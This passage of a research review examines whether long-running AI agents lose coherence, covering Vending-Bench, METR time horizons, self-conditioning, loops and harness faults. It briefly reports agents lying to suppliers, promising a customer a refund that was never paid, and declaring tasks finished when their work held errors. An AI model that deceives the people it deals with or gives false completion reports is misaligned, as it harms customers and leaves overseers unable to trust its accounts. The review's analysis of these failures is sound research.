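| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.1% |

The dollar amounts are not comparable with those of the first version, which had different rules and shorter runs. The agents' behavior is a more useful comparison. In 2025, models used their tools less and less as a run went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days. According to Andon Labs, the top models in the new version tend to use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse.

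In February 2026, Andon Labs said that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence, although most had been terrible at it when Andon Labs created the benchmark. The blogger thezvi quotes this statement, which was about Claude Opus 4.6, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Opus 4.6 stood out because it negotiated well, chose good prices and built up a network of suppliers. It was also the first model that Andon Labs had seen go back to its own notes to check which suppliers had been good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a long summary every evening but never reread any of them.

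The claim covers only the best models. Grok 4.3 ended the year with an average of $35, so even in 2026 a model could lose nearly all its starting money. That balance alone doesn't show whether the model had a meltdown or diligently overpaid for months.

### What the balance measures now

The money an agent finished with was never a very good measure of its coherence. Sonnet's agent wrote to the FBI and still finished with $476, more than four of the other models earned on average. It kept that money because simulated time stops when an agent stops acting, so the agent pays no more fees. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent can stay on task for all 365 days and still end up far below $63,000 because it pays its suppliers too much.

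Newer models have sometimes earned less than older ones, which would be surprising if the balance mainly measured coherence. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had done much worse than Opus 4.7, and that the later Claude Fable 5 had also scored lower. Andon Labs first suspected a fault in its benchmark. Petersson then found a likely reason in the document Anthropic published with Opus 4.8. By Petersson's account, it said the company had dropped a part of the training meant to teach business skills. If so, Opus 4.8's lower score would reflect a missing skill rather than a return of old breakdowns.

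That is plausible, but nobody has retrained the model with the missing part to check. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes failures of both kinds. Some were bad business decisions. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it accepted prices about twice as high. Other failures look more like an agent losing track of what it was doing. It left its machine mostly empty for long stretches, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, two of which differed only in whether their names were in capitals.

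Andon Labs tested this by running Opus 4.8 with less reasoning before each action, and it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The company attributes the difference to *compaction*, in which the program replaces older text with a shorter version when the context window fills up. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens and went through more than twice as many compactions, so it may have lost details it needed. This would be a failure of coherence caused by the model's own long reasoning. The same explanation does not fit Fable 5, which scored below Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning, with little difference between levels, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

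Honesty is a third influence on the balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never paid it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, and avoiding it may have cost the model some money. But the company also reports that GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied, so a high score does not require lying.

The balance therefore depends on bargaining skill, caution and scruples as well as coherence. Among the leading models, those three other traits probably account for most of the differences. A very low balance might still mean that the model broke down, but someone would have to read the log of the run to find out.

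### Mistakes in real businesses

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The agents running the shop and the café decided they needed human staff, advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people. None of the agents in the 2025 simulation managed anything so complicated, and the real businesses have run for months.

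They have mostly lost money. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café lost 6,000 (Petersson does not name the currency) and once gave a customer a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 then took over. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because the sales records showed no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time.

This is bad reasoning, but it isn't incoherence in the sense meant here. The agent remembered what it was running, looked up the right records and gave an answer that fit the question. A human manager could make the same mistake. The radio stations are a less clear case. They sold a $250 advertising slot, but they usually spent money as soon as it came in, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of a longer-term plan. That could be poor judgment about money, or it could be a lack of direction, like that of a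 story that never gets anywhere.

### Slower kinds of decline

An agent may also get gradually worse without ever melting down. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this in programming by having an agent write a program, then repeatedly extend its own code to meet new requirements. No model in the study completed any problem from the first requirement to the last. In about four runs out of five, the code's structure deteriorated as more of its complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions. The code also became more repetitive.

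Each change to the code can look reasonable on its own, and the damage becomes visible only when a later change is hard to make. An agent's work can therefore get worse even while the agent keeps working steadily for a long time, as the best ones do in Vending-Bench 2. This decay doesn't prove that the agent has lost track of its task, since human programmers produce the same kind of mess when they are in a hurry.

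*Beyond pass@1* (2026) recorded when meltdowns began across more than 23,000 runs of ten models on tasks of different lengths. Its title refers to the usual measure of how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Reliability fell sharply with task length in software engineering but barely at all in document processing, so length alone does not determine how reliable agents are.

The strongest models in the study had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. According to the study, they attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes spiral out of control, while weaker models fail in simpler ways before they get that far. GPT-2 Small's low rate of self-contradiction had a similar cause. On this evidence, meltdowns could become more common as models improve, at least for a while.

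The HORIZON study (2026) found that agents that did well on short tasks often broke down on longer ones. It collected more than 3,100 *trajectories*, each a complete record of what an agent did, from versions of GPT-5 and from Claude models in four kinds of work. An AI judge assigned causes to the failures, and people checked a sample of its decisions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and all three studies came out before GPT-6 Astra, so none of them shows how often the current leading models fail.

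Even a coherent agent can gradually depart from the goal it was given, a failure called *goal drift*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then pressured them to pursue a different one. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context grew, the models became more likely to continue the pattern of their recent actions, and drift correlated with this tendency. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and Sonnet's result shows that good adherence was possible even then.

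For the newest models, most of the evidence is anecdotal. Early testers used more than 20 billion tokens on GPT-6 Astra, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. That is about a hundred times the length of a run in the first Vending-Bench, but the report relies on enthusiastic users' impressions rather than a count of failures. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, in which the model grew potatoes for several hours after an exploding monster killed its character. It still got further than any other AI system had. Growing food is sensible in Minecraft, but not for that long, and the episode resembles Gemini 2.0 Flash's long idle spell and subsequent recovery.

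### How long a task agents can finish

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which each agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the number of steps the agent takes.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered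 that much too conservative.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Measurement was still a problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

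Reliable success covers much shorter tasks. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR does not assume that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Its method treats difficulty as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. If the risk were constant, as in LeCun's formula, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes:

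$$137\times\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 44$$

GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than it would have if its risk of failure were constant throughout a task. Some tasks were probably too hard for it regardless of length, which is a separate problem from losing coherence.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and also found that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. For the systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent progress more impressive, because it took place in the range where difficulty rises with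 task length.

A longer horizon does mean that agents now stay coherent for longer, since an agent that becomes incoherent after an hour can't finish a day's work. But a failed task counts the same whether the agent became incoherent or couldn't find the bug, so the horizon can't show what share of the remaining failures comes from incoherence.

### Measuring breakdowns on the same task

The leading models have probably stopped giving up on simple jobs the way the models of early 2025 did. Andon Labs' reading of its own runs supports this, as do the steady tool use and the longer horizons. It is harder to tell whether meltdowns have disappeared or only become uncommon, because the published averages come from five or six runs per model. A model that melted down in one run out of ten would still get through five runs without a meltdown 59% of the time.

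Thirty runs would be much more informative, because a model with a 10% meltdown rate would complete all of them without a meltdown only 4% of the time. Andon Labs puts the price of one simulated year at $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 30 runs would cost about $24,000 with Astra or $3,100 with Sol.

The cleanest comparison would use the original Vending-Bench with its 30,000-token memory, because a harder test changes the task along with the model. For each run, the testers would report the money and the day on which sales stopped. They could also send every agent a delivery notice before the goods arrive, which misled the earlier models, and record how many messages pass before the agent checks its storage again. A model that has learned to recover would find the mistake within a few messages and go back to selling drinks, while one that is only better at avoiding false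 assumptions would do well until it met one it could not avoid.

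## Whether agent breakdowns have the same cause as GPT-2's loops

Two breakdowns can be alike in appearance, in mechanism, or in how they respond to remedies. An agent that announces the same tool call for 1,300 messages looks like GPT-2 repeating the name of a Mexican university. The two share a mechanism only if the same process inside the model produces both, and they respond alike if whatever cures one, such as random sampling, also cures the other.

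An agent's breakdown may look like GPT-2's loops, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a program that has to keep writing after it has run out of useful things to do will probably repeat itself, whatever stopped its progress. GPT-2's loops came from greedy decoding and self-reinforcement. An agent fails by the same mechanism only if its own earlier output makes further bad output more likely. The main alternative is that the agent acts sensibly on a wrong picture of its situation, either because it lost track of events or because the software around it deleted information it needed.

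### Counterparts of the four old failures

| In GPT-2's text | In an agent's run | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The agent makes the same tool call again and gets the same result | Agents often have good reason to repeat a call, such as rerunning a test after changing the code |
| Topic drift | Goal drift | GPT-2 had no task and often drifted because sampling picked an odd word; an agent may drift because of something it read |
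| Self-contradiction | The agent acts on a belief that conflicts with an earlier result, such as treating undelivered goods as in stock | The conflict is with the outside world as well as with earlier text |
| Loss of thread | The agent drops its plan or declares a half-finished job done | An agent may also stop because the job is too hard for it |

Some agent failures have no counterpart in GPT-2's text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes "history error accumulation", in which a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, introduces errors into a table that later steps reuse. The final output is wrong but consistent with itself, so it lacks the contradictions that a careful reader could find in GPT-2's text.

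Agents' loops resemble GPT-2's more closely than their other breakdowns resemble early models' failures, and researchers have run the most experiments on loops and error rates. There is much less evidence on whether agents' goal drift is related to incoherence in early models' text, such as whales turning into birds.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is trivial and the only difficulty is to keep going. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −5, the correct replies are 12 and then 7. The researchers supply both the knowledge and the plan (which words to add, and when), so a failure can only come from carrying out the plan. In the main test,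 the models replied with only the total and wrote no reasoning.

All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than small ones, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just an early mistake carried forward.

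The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This harm was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. But when more of the past answers were wrong, accuracy dropped further, even in these large models. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect, which is called *self-conditioning*.

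With their thinking mode switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text in the likeliest way. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since the software removes their old reasoning and they didn't refer to past answers in their new reasoning. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not stop past errors from lowering their accuracy.

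Clearing older turns from the history also helped. The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B kept in its context, the longer it kept going. This works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

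In another test, the model received many words at once and had to give the final total. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, could add no more than six. If an error was equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps. So by 2025, GPT-5 could write a very long calculation, with its own output fed back as input throughout, without its errors leading to more and more errors.

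### How much self-conditioning resembles a loop

Sinha and colleagues' explanation of self-conditioning would also fit GPT-2. A language model learns to continue its context in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Exposure bias predicts the same thing, and Sinha and colleagues note that researchers had proposed reinforcement learning as a cure for exposure bias as early as 2015.

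But a loop repeats the same string, while the models in the running-sum task produced new wrong numbers. Random sampling almost eliminated GPT-2's loops, whereas changing the temperature did not alter the trends in the running-sum task. Training for reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 but made loops more common in the models that Pipis and colleagues tested, which would be surprising if both faults had a single cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because the loops occurred inside one chain of reasoning and the injected errors were in earlier turns. Planting errors in the middle of a reasoning chain would be a fairer test.

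Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by searching other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for mentions of repeated mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons.

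The best evidence for copying in agents comes from very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the probability of a faulty tool call in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, before and after the transcript included the call and its error message. The call became more likely in all six models, although the error message should have made it less likely. The odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8. In a choice between four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

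Gumaan then swapped the error message for a neutral reply that did not reveal whether the call had worked. If $P_0$ is the probability of the call at the start, $P_n$ its probability after the neutral reply and $P_f$ its probability after the error message, then

$$\ln\frac{P_f}{P_0}=\ln\frac{P_n}{P_0}+\ln\frac{P_f}{P_n}$$

The first term on the right measures the effect of having the text of the failed call in the context, and the second measures the effect of learning that the call failed. The text accounted for 83% of the harm. Replacing it with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the harm, while an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. This is self-reinforcement of a tool call, despite an error message that should have discouraged it. However, the copying effect weakened as the models got larger, and even the largest was far smaller than the models people use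 as agents.

One suggestive report about a large model is Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, although the model accepts more than a million tokens. Google calls this anecdotal. The agent's setup, quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), already included a summary of the action log every 100 turns, criticism from a second copy of Gemini every 25 turns, and instructions to explore as safeguards. The behavior is consistent with copying, but also with a model that uses very long text poorly, regardless of who wrote it.

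### Acting on a wrong picture of the world

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents lose track of the world before they start to act badly. They built three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, getting through locked doors, and running a chain of software tools. The agent kept a written record of its surroundings. At each step, the model chose an action from the record, and a separate call to the same model updated the record with the result. The simulator tracked the true state, so Song and Cai could check the record against it at every step.

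The record counted as failed once its average accuracy over the last few steps fell below one half. The agent's choices counted as failed at its first impossible action, such as going through a door without the key. Among failed runs in which both failures occurred, the record failed first in 71% to 78%, depending on the task and the model, and the choices failed first in at most 3%. In the rest, both failed at the same step. The record typically failed two steps before the choices did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 moved objects, for example, its record was 84% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 39% accurate when it took that action.

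The failures also set in abruptly. Haiku succeeded in every run of this task with five objects to track, and in none with 20. Song and Cai argue that accumulating small errors would have caused a more gradual decline. That isn't certain, because more objects could also raise the error rate at every step, which would make success over a long run fall steeply without any threshold.

The design partly explains the order of events. Choosing one legal move from a correct record is easy, but an agent that chooses its actions from a written record will act wrongly soon after the record goes wrong. Song and Cai also did not test why the record went wrong. Self-conditioning could be the cause, since the model updates a record it wrote itself.

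Still, this kind of failure resembles GPT-2's contradictions more than its loops. It is close to the weakness Gary Marcus saw in GPT-2, the lack of a lasting model of the situation.

### Information that never reached the model

Agents sometimes break down because of the *harness*, the software that runs the loop, calls the tools and manages the memory, rather than the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the length of task an agent can complete often depends more on its harness than on its model.

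*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, describes agents that repeated finished work because it was missing from their context. The requested length of the summaries did not match the space available for them, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

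*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information contributes to loops. Its agents solved programming puzzles by calling tools, and a run counted as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got exactly the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarized everything beyond 4,096 tokens.

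They then took 300 histories and removed the record of the latest tool call from a copy of each. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record in place and 48.8% of the time without it. Seeing the record made the model far less likely to repeat the call, which is the opposite of self-reinforcement.

Copying the exact words doesn't seem to have mattered much either. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the looping call 15.3% of the time with the original record and 17.6% of the time when that record was replaced by a one-line statement of the call and its result. In Gumaan's much smaller models, rewording had removed most of the harm. But missing information can't explain every loop, since Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs with all the information in its context. Even a quarter of the summarized runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for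 word.

Error messages can matter in the same way. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that an agent went straight on to edit the file when an error message stayed in its context. When the researchers hid the message, the agent ran another command and got the same error again.

### Variation between attempts

The word "incoherent" has another meaning in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether AI systems that fail do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. To find out, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

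$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. If a model's program passes a test in a share $p$ of attempts, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore $p$. A model that fails every time has an incoherence of zero, and one that fails once in ten attempts has an incoherence of 0.9.

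By this definition, an agent that falls into the same loop on every attempt is perfectly coherent, as is GPT-2 under greedy decoding, which produces the same text every time. An agent that gives a different, well-argued wrong answer on each attempt is highly incoherent, though no single answer contains a loop or a contradiction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, their errors were more incoherent. Even among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors varied more. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

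These results fit both explanations of agent breakdowns, and Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism. The results still matter for choosing a remedy. Averaging several attempts helps if the failures differ from one attempt to the next, but not if the agent gets stuck in the same place every time. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Even where averaging would help, an agent that has already sent emails may not be able to start over.

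### Tests that would tell the causes apart

| Test | Prediction if the agent is continuing its own bad output | Prediction if the agent has a wrong picture of the world | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the history | Fewer errors, because the bad examples are gone | Fewer errors only if the new history matches the world | On running sums and with agents |
| Change the sampling | More randomness frees an agent from a loop | Little change | Only in part |
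| Enlarge the model | Little change, going by the running sums | The agent keeps track of more, so it fails later | On running sums and with agents |
| Restart with a summary | Fewer errors | More errors, unless the summary keeps the necessary facts | With agents |

If a fault in the harness caused the breakdowns instead, changing the sampling would hardly help, a larger model could only make better guesses about what was missing, and repairing the software would cure the problem.

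Correcting the history helped in the running-sum task, where the error existed only in the text. An agent's mistakes also change files, databases and orders. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) tests corrections on a planning task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a week of meals. The researchers saved 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original history, the new agents got 50% of the next few entries right. This fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. Accuracy was 66% with a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% with a note that had no useful content.

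Editing the history made results worse, when it should have helped if bad examples in the context were the main problem. The agents probably assumed the work was already done. However, more of the loss occurred on other entries than on the edited one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The note that did help also contained the answer, so the comparison does not show that honesty alone helped.

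Their second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They separately varied whether a change had reached the database and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. The table shows how often the agents then completed the whole task.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

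The agents did best when the history was accurate, even when it recorded a failure. False records also arise without tampering. In the original planning runs, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that a success message had confirmed.

Changing the sampling made no difference to the trends in the running-sum task. The evidence for agents is only suggestive. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3-8B repeated the looping call 15.6% of the time under greedy decoding and 15.3% at a temperature of 0.7, but the two rates were measured at different sets of points, so they aren't directly comparable. Chen, Singh and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the closest equivalent to a repetition penalty for actions. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the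 blocker. Noise in the input may have more effect. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found fewer repeated sequences of actions when random errors corrupted what the model could observe, and more success in conditions with fewer loops. Noise changes the context at every step, so the model is less likely to face exactly the situation that produced its last action.

Larger size seems to help within a family of models trained the same way, but it does not determine where a model breaks down. With summarized histories, Qwen3 agents looped in 57.3% of runs with 8 billion parameters, 42.9% with 14 billion and 38.5% with 32 billion. But in Song and Cai's object-moving task, GPT-4o mini could keep track of about 19 things before it collapsed, compared with about 16 for the larger GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

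Restarting with a summary often makes agents worse, though it should help if old mistakes are the problem. In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) saved agents' runs after some failed attempts and then kept, summarized or deleted the record of those failures. Qwen3-4B succeeded 96.3% of the time with the full record, 81.5% with a summary and 73.0% with the record deleted. The larger Qwen3 models lost less, but they also did best with the full record. These figures are biased toward keeping the record, because the researchers used only tasks that an agent had already completed with its full history. In one case, though, they tested the same record and the same summary at two points in a run. The agent succeeded only with the full record at step 15, but at step 27 the summary worked just as well and was cheaper.

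Even Gumaan's small models, which showed the clearest copying, repeated failed calls most often after a clean restart. Deleting the failure restores the exact context that led to it, so a model that always takes its most likely action makes the same call again. The probability measurements did not show this because they used faulty calls written by Gumaan instead of the models' own. The running-sum models benefited from forgetting because the last total contained everything they needed, but an agent's context is often its only record of what it has tried. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleting all of an agent's past reasoning lowered its score from 0.872 to 0.675, but deleting later reasoning did no harm once the relevant code was on disk.

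Of the remedies for looping, training has the most similar effect on the old loops and the new ones. DITTO trained a model not to repeat sentences, and Chen, Singh and colleagues did something similar with actions. They collected 8,000 cases in which Qwen3-8B had looped and later done something else, and trained it to prefer the later action. The share of looping runs fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely moved, from 25.1% to 25.9%. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one now often simply ended the task, so this model's loops were largely a symptom of its inability to find a useful next action. The same training helped Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. But training can correct many unrelated faults, so its effect on both kinds of loop is only weak evidence that they have the same cause.

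The decisive experiment would combine these tests on agents that are already stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes some of the parts, such as planting a false premise at a chosen step and varying how long an agent must remember a fact before using it. Researchers would save each stuck agent with its files and tool state, then restart it many times from that point. Some copies would get the same history in different words, some would get a true statement of the current situation, and some would run at a higher temperature. If rewording or a higher temperature freed the agents, they were copying themselves, but if only the true statement worked, they had lost track of their situation. The experiment would matter most on a leading model of late 2026, because the clearest evidence for copying comes from models with fewer than two billion parameters.
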